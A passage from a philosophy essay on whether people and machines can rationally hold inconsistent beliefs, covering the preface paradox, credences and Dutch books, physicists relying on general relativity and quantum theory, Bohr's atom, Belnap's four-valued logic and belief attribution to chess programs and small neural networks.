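His own explanation is that what people believe depends on which possibilities they are taking seriously. A person believes p in a given context if, among the possibilities she takes seriously there, p is true in all the ones she finds most plausible. When Jennifer writes about a battle, she considers other ways it might have gone and rules them out. When she writes the preface, she considers possibilities in which she has made a mistake somewhere, and finds these more plausible than a faultless book. The book contains an error in all of them, so she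 believes that it contains one. But the error isn't in the same place in all of them, so no particular claim is true in every one. So while writing the preface she doesn't fully believe the claims in the book, though she may think each of them very likely.

On this view, Jennifer can believe p in one context and deny it in another without violating any plausible requirement. Clarke reasons that people consider the premises of an argument together, so respecting valid arguments requires consistency only within a context.

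He considers the objection that if Jennifer looked at all her evidence at once, she ought to believe every claim and also believe that one was false. He replies that nobody can think about a whole book at once, and that authors rarely attach such disclaimers to journal articles, which are short enough to consider all at once. Even an ideal thinker, he adds, shouldn't have inconsistent beliefs like these. Suppose one expert tells Jennifer that team A won't win a basketball game, and another tells her that team B won't. She knows a draw is possible but extremely rare. She clearly shouldn't believe both experts and also believe that one of them is wrong. She should believe only that there is evidence for each prediction.

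Neither reply is strong. The credences in the betting example explain equally well why articles lack disclaimers, since an author with only 50 claims should think it more likely than not that all of them are true. The basketball case involves just three claims that cannot all be true, so coherent credences in them can average no more than two thirds. That limit explains why Jennifer shouldn't be confident of all three, without any requirement of consistency. With 501 such claims, the average can be as high as 500/501, so an author can be confident of each one.

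Clarke's account also has to explain what the author does while writing the preface. Suppose a colleague phones to ask the date of a siege for a museum plaque, and she tells him without hesitation. If she doesn't fully believe any of her claims at that moment, some other state guides her answer. Clarke could say that the call changes the context, which he thinks can happen quite fluidly. Or he could say that she only needs to think the date very probably right, but then something much like a credence is guiding her.

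### Whether credences can replace beliefs

Christensen allows that people have outright beliefs, but he holds that the requirements of rationality apply directly to degrees of confidence, or credences. One could easily go further and claim that credences explain everything the author does and that "she believes it" is a rough report of them. One reason to claim this is that beliefs vary too much in confidence. *Epistemic Consistency for Partial Believers* gives the example of someone who believes both that he will eat Italian sausages tonight and that the sun will set, but is much less confident about the sausages. He would take risks on the sunset that he would refuse to take on his dinner.

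If the bookmaker raises the loss from $50 to $200, a bet on one of the historian's claims loses $1.01 on average, and she should refuse it even though she has learned nothing new about the siege. Her credence of 0.99 explains why she accepted the earlier bet and turns down this one, which her belief in the claim alone doesn't explain.

Clarke would say that the higher stakes make her take more possibilities of error seriously, so she stops fully believing the claim. He says that if he had to stake his house on naming the current president, he would make sure to rule out even unusual sources of error. This could describe the historian, but it implies that she loses a belief when the bookmaker changes a number and regains it when he changes it back. A steady credence explains the same choices more simply.

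A good objection to describing her beliefs as credences is that nobody has a credence of exactly 0.99 in the date of a siege. Johnston points out that people don't ordinarily describe beliefs so precisely, and she finds it less clear how someone should act on a credence than on an outright belief. A historian asked why she wrote 1487 will say she believes that was the year. A defender of credences can reply that she needn't consult a number to have a credence, since a theorist can ascribe one from the risks she would take. That reply works, but when no risk is in question, "She believes it was 1487" explains what she typed as well as any credence would. Credences are more useful when the stakes change or when many claims have to be true together.

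Talbott objects that the argument from human error also counts against Christensen's own standard. He imagines a psychologist, Amos, who knows that even people trained in statistics often violate the laws of probability, but insists that his own credences are perfectly coherent. Amos is as conceited as an author who claims to have written a faultless book. Talbott adds that coherence requires certainty about every mathematical truth. The trillionth digit of pi is 2. Without looking it up, a perfectly coherent person would be sure of that, but a sensible person would give each of the ten digits a credence of about 0.1.

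Christensen admits that his standard is an extreme idealisation. Talbott's examples count against it as a standard for human beings, but they don't show that credences fail to explain action. Someone who will pay only ten cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the digit is 7 is acting on a credence of 0.1, even though that credence is incoherent.

Unlike the author of 500 claims, an author with incoherent credences can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose another historian writes an article with 50 claims, has a credence of 0.99 in each, and out of modesty has a credence of 0.9 that the article contains an error. At the fair prices that *Decision Theory* derives from credences, she will pay $49.50 for dollar tickets on the 50 claims and 90 cents for one on the error, or $50.40 in total. If there are no errors, the 50 claim tickets pay $50. If there is one error,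 49 claim tickets and the error ticket pay, which again makes $50, and further errors reduce the total. She loses at least 40 cents whatever the facts are. To avoid this, she should lower either her credence that the article contains an error or her credences in the claims.

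## A physicist who works with two incompatible theories

The historian can be nearly certain of each of her 501 beliefs because they conflict only as a whole set, but general relativity and quantum theory conflict as a pair. If each is supposed to hold everywhere, at most one is true, and a physicist with coherent credences can't have a credence above one half in both. Yet physicists rely on both every day, with confidence well above one half. If their credences are coherent, they must be confident of claims weaker than the two theories in full.

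### Where the theories conflict

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Matter determines the curvature through the equation

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}.$$

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of spacetime at a point, and the right side describes the energy, momentum and pressure of the matter there. Both sides have a definite value at every point. But in quantum theory, an object can be in a superposition of two places. It then has no definite position, though anyone who looks for it will find it in one place or the other.

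Suppose a physicist puts a small metal ball into a superposition of being on the left and on the right of a table, and hangs a lighter ball nearby to detect its gravity. Einstein's equation needs a definite arrangement of matter. If the physicist enters the average, with half of the ball's mass on each side, the lighter ball should move as if half the mass were in each place. But anyone who looks will find the whole ball on one side. If it's on the left, half of its mass would have to jump across the table, which Einstein's equation doesn't allow. The physicist could instead suppose that the gravitational field is in a superposition too, but then the curvature has no definite value and the equation isn't strictly true. The gravity of anything that physicists have so far put into such a state is far too weak to show which description is right, if either is.

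Physicists can also treat gravity as a quantum field, much as they treat electromagnetism, and they get sensible answers at ordinary energies. But at extremely high energies, the calculations require infinitely many new constants that physicists would have to measure by experiment. This becomes a serious problem near the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, so physicists expect to need a new theory for the centres of black holes and the first moments of the universe.

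The two theories rarely conflict anywhere else. General relativity works very well for planets, satellites and colliding black holes, where any quantum effects on gravity are too small to detect. Quantum theory works very well for atoms and molecules, where gravity hardly matters. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the proton and the electron is about $2 \times 10^{39}$ times as strong as the gravitational attraction, so a chemist can ignore gravity without any measurable error.

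### Setting a satellite's clock

Satellite navigation depends on both theories. A GPS receiver finds its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal and multiplying by the speed of light, so the satellites carry very accurate atomic clocks. These clocks rely on quantum theory. An atom can have only certain energies, and it absorbs radiation of frequency $\nu$ when $h\nu$ equals the difference between two of them, where $h$ is Planck's constant. Every caesium atom has the same energies, so engineers can tune the microwaves in every caesium clock to the same 9,192,631,770 cycles a second.

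Relativity affects these clocks in two ways. The satellites travel at 3.874 kilometres a second, according to Penn State's *The Satellite Clock*, and clocks that move run slow. With $v$ for the speed of the satellite and $c$ for the speed of light, the loss over the 86,400 seconds in a day is about

$$\frac{v^2}{2c^2} \times 86{,}400 \approx 7 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or 7 microseconds. Gravity is weaker at the height of the satellites than on the ground, and clocks in weaker gravity run fast. Ohio State University puts this gain at 45 microseconds a day, so on balance the clocks gain about 38.

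Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so a distance measured with a clock that had run uncorrected for a day would be wrong by that much. Ohio State's physicists say that an uncorrected position would be false after two minutes, when the error in distance would be about 16 metres. A laboratory that compares clocks could detect the speed effect alone much sooner. Ashby, in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, calculates that it would put a clock wrong by a few hundredths of a nanosecond in less than half a second. Engineers remove most of the error before launch by setting each clock to run slow by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, and the satellites broadcast a correction for the rest.

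To set one of these clocks, an engineer needs quantum theory to know that the atoms will keep the same frequency, and general relativity to know how much to slow the clock. She only needs to believe that caesium atoms in orbit have the energies quantum theory predicts and that clocks at that height gain as much as general relativity predicts, not that either theory holds everywhere. These two beliefs can both be true. She can combine them in one calculation, which Lewis could not do with his beliefs about the street and the railroad, and no bookmaker could sell her a pair of tickets that was certain to lose.

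Restricting beliefs to a domain does not resolve every inconsistency. Lewis could not have saved his beliefs about Princeton by saying that Nassau Street runs east–west when he is on it and northeast–southwest when he is on the train, because the street's direction doesn't depend on where he is. The engineer restricts each theory to certain physical conditions, regardless of where she is when she thinks about them. This restriction also has independent support, since physicists have tested each theory thoroughly in some conditions and not at all in others. We can also ask her where she would stop relying on each theory, which we can't do with a neural network trained only to predict orbits.

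Perhaps she has never thought about this. If a colleague described the ball in two places, she would probably say that she didn't know what its gravity would be, which suggests that her beliefs were restricted all along. If she insisted instead that both theories were exactly right about the ball, she would be more like the person in the 2017 question, who believes that both correspond to reality. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent, but she would set the clock the same way, because the unrestricted beliefs contribute nothing to that action.

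### Accepting a theory

Physicists may accept a theory without believing it, even in the domain where they use it. Philosophers have different accounts of acceptance, and not all of these accounts allow someone to accept two incompatible theories.

Bas van Fraassen held in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the only belief involved in accepting a theory is that it is right about everything observable. Someone who accepts quantum theory also commits to working in its terms, but can remain agnostic about whether electrons exist. In this sense of acceptance, nobody can consistently accept two theories that disagree about something observable. General relativity and quantum theory are such a pair if, each taken without restriction, they imply different movements of the lighter ball.

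L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. He held that people can choose what they accept but not what they believe. He also thought that people who accept some claims are committed to accepting anything they can see follows from them. A physicist who accepted both theories without restriction would therefore be committed to accepting a contradiction once she saw that the theories implied one.

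Michael Bratman's version suits her better, because he allowed acceptance to vary with context. In one of his examples, a man planning building work assumes, for his budget, that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, but he would bet on the final bill according to what he actually expects. A physicist can likewise treat space as flat when she designs a laser and as curved when she calculates an orbit. Norby complained that fragments of belief are hard to tell apart from acceptance, but her case is plainly acceptance, since she would refuse a bet that the space in her laboratory is exactly flat.

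### Pursuing a theory

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which he took to mean treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. His unit of analysis was the research tradition, a family of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. According to Godfrey-Smith (2020), Laudan thought that scientists should accept the theories that currently solve the most problems, but that it can be rational to work on a marginal tradition that is making spectacular progress.

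In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan pointed out that scientists sometimes alternate between two mutually inconsistent research traditions. During a scientific revolution, for example, someone may spend part of the week on the dominant tradition and part on a less developed rival. Laudan argued that this common practice would make no sense if scientists should work only on theories they accept and should never accept inconsistent ones. His explanation was that scientists can pursue a tradition without accepting it, so working in both doesn't require them to believe both, or even to accept both.

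Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, takes Laudan to suggest that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than all of its rivals. She criticises this suggestion in light of the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule gives little help with a theory proposed last month, which has no record of progress. It also gives no reason to divide one's time between traditions, since only one can be progressing faster than all the others.

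*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) allows a wider range of reasons for pursuing a theory. The theory may be testable, come with a useful analogy, or suggest new experiments. These reasons don't have to be evidence that the theory is true. A physicist may make better use of their time working on a theory that an experiment could refute next month than on a more probable one that nobody knows how to test.

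Researchers often do more than pursue a theory, though. They argue for it at conferences and defend it against critics for years. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, thinks that such commitment is good for inquiry but that belief doesn't explain it well, because researchers know that many equally capable colleagues disagree with them. He calls the attitude behind this commitment endorsement, and holds that it can be rational even when the researcher has a low credence in the theory. Some philosophers object that this makes advocates insincere. The objection has some force if a physicist privately thinks her theory is unlikely but tells a student it is true, and less in a research seminar, where everyone knows that people are making the best case for their own ideas.

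### Ten months on two theories

Suppose that a physicist has ten months to spend on two rival theories. Her credence is 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. If she spends $n$ months on the true theory, her chance of a discovery is

$$1 - 0.8^n,$$

and work on the false theory leads nowhere. Each month on the true theory thus has a 20 per cent chance of success if the earlier months have failed. If she spends $a$ months on the first theory and the rest on the second, her overall chance of a discovery is

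$$0.6\,(1-0.8^{a}) + 0.4\,(1-0.8^{10-a}).$$

| Months on the first theory | Months on the second theory | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 36% |

In whole months, her best split is six on the favourite and four on the rival. Her first month on the favourite adds 12 percentage points, her second adds 9.6, and a third would add only 7.7. A first month on the rival adds 8, so she should spend the third month on the rival. This result depends on each month of work on a theory being worth less than the one before. If a theory yielded nothing until she had spent eight months on it, the six-to-four split would be certain to fail.

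To choose this split, she needs only credences in the theories, and they can be quite low. Suppose her credences are 0.3 and 0.2, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both theories are false. Every chance in the table is then half as large, but six to four is still the best split. She now thinks each theory is probably false, so it would be odd to say that she believes either.

Believing both theories would only make the calculation go wrong. If she had a credence of 0.9 in each theory while knowing that they could not both be true, the same calculation would give her a 121 per cent chance of a discovery from an even split. If she were certain of the first theory, she would see no point in working on the second. The 2017 questioner was right that following two incompatible lines of inquiry at once has an advantage, but the advantage comes from being unsure which is right.

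Ten physicists with a month each can divide the work in the same way, without any of them having to work on both theories. If six are already working on the favourite, a seventh would add about 3 percentage points by joining them and about 8 by starting on the rival, so she has good reason to pursue the theory she thinks less likely. Fleisher's *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons* counts a better division of labour among researchers as a reason to pursue a theory.

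### Bohr's atom

It is fairly easy to understand how a physicist can work on two incompatible theories in different months. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom is a harder case, because a single calculation uses classical physics and contradicts part of it. In his model of hydrogen, one electron of mass $m$ and charge $-e$ circles a proton at speed $v$ and distance $r$. In modern notation, and in units that keep the electric force simple, the calculation goes as follows.

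1. By classical mechanics, the electric attraction provides exactly the force needed to keep the electron in a circle:

$$\frac{e^2}{r^2} = \frac{mv^2}{r}.$$

2. Classical mechanics allows a circle of any size. Bohr allowed only those for which the electron's angular momentum is a whole number $n$ times $\hbar$, which is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$:

$$mvr = n\hbar.$$

3. Together these give the sizes of the permitted orbits:

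$$r = \frac{n^2\hbar^2}{me^2}.$$

4. The electron's energy of motion is $e^2/2r$ and its electric potential energy is $-e^2/r$. Its total energy is therefore

$$E_n = -\frac{e^2}{2r} = -\frac{me^4}{2\hbar^2 n^2}.$$

5. An electron that stays in a permitted orbit gives off no light. When it jumps from orbit $j$ to a lower orbit $k$, the atom emits light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by $h$:

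$$\nu = \frac{E_j - E_k}{h} = R\left(\frac{1}{k^2}-\frac{1}{j^2}\right).$$

The factor in front of the brackets, $R = me^4/(4\pi\hbar^3)$, is about $3.29 \times 10^{15}$ cycles a second. For a jump from the third orbit to the second, the frequency is

$$3.29\times10^{15}\times\left(\frac14-\frac19\right) = 3.29\times10^{15}\times\frac{5}{36} \approx 4.57\times10^{14}.$$

Dividing the speed of light by this gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of the bright red line in the light of glowing hydrogen. Bohr had less accurate values for the constants and got $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ for the factor in front, which would put the line at about 696 nanometres. That was impressively close, since he had calculated the factor from properties of the electron and Planck's constant without fitting it to the spectrum.

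The problem is in the fifth step. An electron moving in a circle constantly changes direction, so it is accelerating, and in classical electrodynamics an accelerating charge radiates. The electron should therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus almost at once, according to the University of Toronto's account of the model. ChemTeam's *The Bohr Model of the Atom* quotes Bohr as saying that his rule for the frequency of the light was "in obvious contrast to the ordinary ideas of electrodynamics".

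Many physicists disliked this. They acknowledged the theory's experimental success but criticised its foundations, or looked for ways to reconcile it with classical physics (Kragh, 2011). Bohr wasn't satisfied either. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (Kragh, 2013) reports that he regarded the model as preliminary and immediately began to modify it, producing a series of related models rather than a single Bohr atom. He behaved like someone pursuing a theory, and he probably didn't fully believe every step of the calculation.

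### Letting only some results through

Bohr's contemporaries could not drop classical electrodynamics, because they needed it to check his prediction. They had to measure the wavelength of the red line, for example by shining the light on a grating of fine parallel lines and seeing where the bright bands fell. They then calculated the wavelength from the bands by treating light as a classical wave. So they had to use the classical theory for light that had left the atom and avoid using it for the electron inside.

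In *Chunk and permeate II*, Brown and Priest (2015) describe this reasoning with a method they introduced in 2004. They divide the physicist's assumptions into internally consistent chunks. Within a chunk, the physicist may use all of classical logic, but only certain kinds of conclusion may pass, or permeate, from one chunk to another to serve as new premises. In Bohr's case, one chunk contains the permitted orbits, the rule that electrons in them don't radiate, and the rule for the frequency of the light. The other contains the classical theory of light. The frequency of the red line passes from the first chunk to the second, and the physicist uses it there to work out where the grating should send the light. The claim that an orbiting electron doesn't radiate stays in the first chunk.

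The restriction on what may pass has to be fairly strict. One might expect it to be enough to let through any conclusion that is consistent with the chunk it enters, but Brown and Priest show why that fails:

1. In the quantum chunk, an orbiting electron does not radiate. By classical logic, it follows that *if* an orbiting electron radiates, the moon is made of cheese, since an "if" claim of this kind counts as true whenever its first part is false.
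2. That conditional is consistent with the classical chunk, as long as nothing there rules out a moon made of cheese. So it may pass.
3. In the classical chunk, an orbiting electron does radiate. So the moon is made of cheese.

In the same way, the classical chunk would acquire every claim that was consistent with it beforehand. If the chunk had left open whether the moon is made of cheese, it would acquire both that claim and its denial. A physicist therefore has to use subject matter, such as frequencies of light, to specify which claims may pass, and can't rely on a general test of consistency.

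This goes beyond what Lewis allowed, because a single prediction about where a bright band will fall needs premises from two chunks that disagree. Lewis had overlooked the conflict in his beliefs, but Bohr knew exactly where his assumptions conflicted with classical physics. He had no better assumptions, so he had reason to keep using both sets, and knowing where they conflicted let him decide deliberately which results to trust.

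The method clearly describes reasoning that worked, but its logic doesn't determine which results should pass. Physicists had already made that judgement from what they knew about physics, which is why Brown and Priest can state the restriction neatly. Someone in 1913 who let through the classical rule that accelerating charges radiate would have derived that atoms collapse, and would have known from the existence of ordinary matter that something had gone wrong.

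They also say that relying on the classical theory in this way "does not require inconsistent beliefs". Some physicists, including Bohr, hoped that the quantum rules governed only how light interacts with matter, and that classical electrodynamics was right about light itself. Others expected a new quantum theory to replace it altogether. Either group could use classical electrodynamics to read a spectrum without believing that it applied inside the atom.

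### Whether the theory was inconsistent

The philosopher Peter Vickers doubts that classical electrodynamics has to be treated as part of Bohr's theory, as it usually is when people call the theory inconsistent. In *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, he notes that Bohr could explain the hydrogen lines with little more from classical electrodynamics than the idea of charge and the law of electric attraction. On that reading, Bohr's theory is internally consistent, though it conflicts with classical electrodynamics. Ernest Rutherford, in whose laboratory the idea of the atomic nucleus had originated, called it a consistent theory as late as 1923.

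Philosophers have found two other possible contradictions in Bohr's theory, one in the electron's sudden jumps between orbits and one in the use of classical light with non-classical orbits. Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, a review of Vickers's book on the subject, dismisses the first. Classical mechanics requires bodies to move continuously, but Bohr never denied that electrons do, and they might jump quickly but smoothly. Muller doesn't see discrete energies as a problem either, since a violin string also vibrates only in certain modes. He adds that any theory meant to succeed where an accepted theory fails has to contradict the accepted theory somewhere.

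A later version of the theory may really have been inconsistent. Vickers (2008), in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom*, concluded that the theory became inconsistent only in 1917, when physicists added a principle about how an atom responds to slow changes in its surroundings. According to Muller, Wolfgang Pauli showed in 1926 that a slow change could take an atom from a permitted state into a forbidden one, in which the electron would swing back and forth through the nucleus. Physicists could have excluded the forbidden states from the principle, but within months they had a new quantum theory and no longer needed to.

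Vickers thinks arguing about what belongs to "the theory" is mostly arguing about a word. He would rather ask whether scientists believed the conflicting assumptions and how they reasoned with them. In his account, they noticed the conflict immediately, and those who took the quantum assumptions seriously came to regard classical electrodynamics as an approximation to a theory that nobody had yet found. They still reasoned from it as if it were exactly true, but they were suspicious of the results because they didn't know how large an error the approximation might introduce. If they had reached a contradiction, they would have backtracked.

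If this is right, physicists did not need a special method of reasoning to avoid explosion. Brown and Priest's chunks would still be useful as a record of which inferences physicists trusted. Vickers's explanation of how they avoided explosion is more persuasive, because it also applies to a physicist who had never worked out exactly where the theories conflicted.

His clearest example of effective reasoning from inconsistent premises is Gustav Kirchhoff's 1882 theory of how light spreads out after passing through a hole in a screen. Kirchhoff assumed that the light in the hole is the same as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the solid part. From these and a few other assumptions, he derived a formula that agreed remarkably well with experiments. Ten years later, Henri Poincaré pointed out that the formula gives values in the hole and behind the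 screen that differ from the ones Kirchhoff had assumed. The contradiction is among the premises of a single derivation, not between two theories. But nobody believed the premises, which describe an infinitely thin and perfectly opaque screen. An optician could rely on the formula at a distance from the hole without believing what it implies about the hole itself.

Vickers and Muller disagree about another common practice. When physicists calculate how a charged particle moves, they usually leave out the force from the particle's own field, although Maxwell's equations imply that this force exists. Vickers thinks they are using an assumption they know to be false. Muller replies that when physicists write that the force is zero, they mean it is nearly zero, which doesn't contradict the equations. Vickers objects that physicists then reason as though it were exactly zero. Neither thinks physicists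 believe the force is exactly zero.

Calculating the red line doesn't require believing both Bohr's theory and all of classical electrodynamics, though some physicist may have believed both, and logic doesn't rule that out. Similarly, setting a satellite's clock doesn't require unrestricted belief in general relativity and quantum theory.

### One credence function per theory

A physicist who moves between theories still has to decide what to do. In *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization*, Liron and Nissan-Rozen (2024) model a rational person who uses several theories as having a separate credence function for each. They focus on partly incommensurable theories, where some of what one theory describes has no place in the other. For example, an economist's study might assume that people choose rationally, while a sociologist's explains the same behaviour by the functions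 that institutions serve. If both studies support the same hypothesis, a minister may have to decide how much to rely on it.

In their model, the minister can look at the hypothesis from either theory's point of view, but each theory's credence function doesn't cover the other theory's evidence. They assume that the minister has the same credence in the hypothesis from both points of view, and updates both credences when either study comes in. They also assume that the economist's evidence doesn't change how strongly the sociologist's evidence would support the hypothesis, or vice versa.

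Suppose the minister starts with a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The economist's evidence is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.75. The sociologist's evidence is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the credence rises to about 0.86. The order of the studies makes no difference. The minister uses this shared credence when making decisions.

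Elga and Rayo's table also gave one person several credence functions, but those functions could assign different probabilities to the same claim, which a bookmaker could exploit. Liron and Nissan-Rozen require the functions to assign the same probability to the hypothesis the person acts on. They say that incommensurable theories need not be incompatible. The minister can regard both studies as reliable without holding inconsistent beliefs.

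Incompatible theories often give different answers to the same question, so the model doesn't fit them directly. In 1913, after the physicist Alfred Fowler complained that some of Bohr's predicted lines didn't match the measurements, Bohr dropped the simplifying assumption that the nucleus is infinitely heavy. The corrected theory fitted better and predicted several lines that nobody had yet observed. Suppose a physicist at the time thought that one of these lines had a 0.9 chance of appearing if Bohr's theory was right, and a 0.1 chance if it was wrong. With a credence of 0.6 in the theory, her credence in the new line should be

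$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58,$$

and she should pay up to 58 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the line appears. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are what she thinks on the supposition that the theory is right or wrong. She can work out what to expect from a supposition without believing it, so having a set of expectations for each theory doesn't mean believing both.

Perhaps she has no definite credence in Bohr's theory, and so none in the new line. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, discusses people in this position, such as someone whose credence that it will rain tomorrow is spread between 10 and 80 per cent. The philosopher Sarah Moss had argued that such a person has to identify with one precise credence to act, and may identify with a different one later. Lennertz argues that identifying with a credence of, say, 80 per cent is accepting, in Bratman's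 and Cohen's sense, that the probability of rain is 80 per cent.

Someone who switches from one credence to another can miss a certain profit. Suppose they are offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if they act on a credence of 0.8 in rain when considering the first bet, they expect to lose $5, and if they act on a credence of 0.1 when considering the second, they expect to lose $7.50, so they refuse both. Moss replies that people can't usually change the credence they identify with so quickly, though they may reasonably do so overnight. A physicist who acted on Bohr's theory one day and on a rival the next might miss a few good bets in the same way, but she would only be accepting different probabilities on different days,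 without believing either theory.

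## A database and a trained network that hold contradictory information

The person who wrote to AskPhilosophers in 2017 also asked whether someone could design a computer to hold contradictory beliefs and act on them. A database can easily store contradictory information, since it keeps whatever people type into it, but using that information is harder. If one clerical error introduced a contradiction, a computer that applied classical logic to everything in its files could derive any claim from it. The computer would also lack the background knowledge that Bohr's contemporaries used to recognize absurd results.

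In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer in this position. It answers questions using information from several sources, and it also draws conclusions from what they supply. It can't check whether a claim is true, so it records only what its sources have said about it. There are four possibilities:

| Value of a claim | Has a source affirmed it? | Has a source denied it? | Value of its denial |
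|---|---|---|---|
| Told true | Yes | No | Told false |
| Told false | No | Yes | Told true |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Neither | No | No | Neither |

The same two questions settle the value of "p and q". It counts as affirmed only if sources have affirmed both parts, and as denied if they have denied at least one. This gives the table for "and":

| and | Told true | Both | Neither | Told false |
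|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Told true** | Told true | Both | Neither | Told false |
| **Both** | Both | Both | Told false | Told false |
| **Neither** | Neither | Told false | Neither | Told false |
| **Told false** | Told false | Told false | Told false | Told false |

The odd entry is "told false" for a conjunction whose first part is "both" and whose second part is "neither". Nobody has affirmed the second part, so the conjunction doesn't count as affirmed, but someone has denied the first part, and that is enough to deny the conjunction.

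Suppose a hotel gives its guests a computer of this kind. A brochure lists the museum as closed on Mondays, and the museum's website lists it as open. The sources agree that the cathedral is open on Mondays and that the ferry doesn't run. A guest asks whether the cathedral is open and the museum closed on Monday.

1. "The museum is open" has the value "both".
2. Its denial, "the museum is closed", therefore also has the value "both".
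3. "The cathedral is open" has the value "told true".
4. In the table, "told true" and "both" give "both", so the computer replies "both".

If the guest asks about the ferry, the computer replies "told false", as it would if the brochure had never mentioned the museum. Classical logic would let it prove that the ferry runs from "either the museum is open or the ferry runs" and "the museum isn't open", as in the argument about the shop and the moon. In Belnap's logic, an "or" claim counts as affirmed if sources have affirmed either part, and as denied only if they have denied both. The either-or claim and "the museum isn't open" therefore each have the value "both", while "the ferry runs" stays at "told false". According to TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, "true" and "both" are the designated values,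 meaning those good enough to assert. The last step of the argument is invalid because it goes from two designated premises to a conclusion that isn't designated.

With this protection, the computer can't in general use a rule that people use constantly, which is to infer "q" from "p or q" and "not p". A programmer could safely allow the rule whenever no source has affirmed p, since the support for "p or q" must then come from q. TPTP also points out that the logic has no "if". A programmer might try to store "if it is Monday, the museum is closed" as "either it isn't Monday or the museum is closed", but the computer would then need the restricted rule to make any use of it.

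Four values may also be too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that gets its information from other computers of Belnap's kind. One computer may report that a claim is true only, and another that it is both true and false. If the server records which of the four reports it has received, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible records. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, adds a fifth value for claims that nobody can know, which "neither" doesn't distinguish from claims that nobody has yet mentioned.

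### When the answer is "both"

Belnap's logic determines what the computer may infer, but not what it should do. Suppose the hotel also uses the computer to sell museum tickets. The programmer writes one rule to sell a Monday ticket if "the museum is open" has a designated value, and another to refuse if "the museum is closed" has one. Both rules apply, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

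The programmer has to add something. The computer could ask the museum, or follow the latest report. It could also weigh its sources. If the website is right nine times in ten and the brochure six times in ten, their errors are independent, and the museum was as likely to be open as closed before either reported, then the odds that it is open are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 6 \text{ to } 1,$$

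or a probability of about 0.86. The computer can then sell tickets as a reasonable gamble, but it is now acting on a credence, and the value "both" has only shown that there was something to weigh.

Alternatively, the programmer could have the lobby screen use the brochure and the ticket desk use the website. The computer would then display "closed on Mondays" while selling tickets for Monday. This is much like the hotel clerk, who told guests one thing and planned her day off by another. An engineer could read the files to see which entry each task had used. Deleting the brochure's entry would change the value of "the museum is open" from "both" to "told true" without affecting the entries for the ferry and the cathedral. The storage here is explicit because anyone with access can find, read and change each item by itself.

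A computer can store contradictory claims and act on each of them, but it is less clear that it has contradictory beliefs. A record that the brochure lists the museum as closed and the website lists it as open is consistent, since both listings exist. The entries become better candidates for belief once different tasks use them as information about the museum, regardless of the source. Even then, the computer differs from Lewis, who never put his conflicting beliefs about Princeton together. If asked whether the museum is both open and not open, the computer would return "both", which is a designated value, so it could assert the contradiction itself.

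### A belief that nobody wrote down

Daniel Dennett described a case in which a belief attributed to a program matched no entry in it. The designer of a chess program told him that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could use it to plan to chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement like "get the queen out early".

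This could happen if the program scores each position by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program would tend to bring it out. The belief is tacit, in that people ascribe it to the program because of how it behaves, although no separate item in the program states it. A person's tacit belief that there are fewer than 11 planets is different because it follows easily from a belief about how many there are, whereas the program has no stored sentence about queens that implies they should come out early.

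Dennett thought such descriptions could be quite correct. As an interpretationist, he applied the same test to computers as to people, according to Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007).

A program could have a tacit belief that conflicts with an explicit one. Suppose a chess program tends to move its queen out early, and its designer adds a help screen that advises beginners to keep the queen at home. The program's advice now conflicts with its play, as with Stalnaker's chess expert, who gave his classmates terrible advice. The designer could delete the advice in a second, but to stop the early queen moves, he would have to change the scoring rule, which would also change how the program uses its knights and bishops.

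### Sixteen propositions in one small network

The chess program has a scoring rule that its designer wrote and can explain. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a network without such a rule. Network A classified 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" (true) was 11000011 00001111.

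Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds a further number called a bias, and converts the total into a level of activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. In symbols,

$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad y = f\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j h_j\Big),$$

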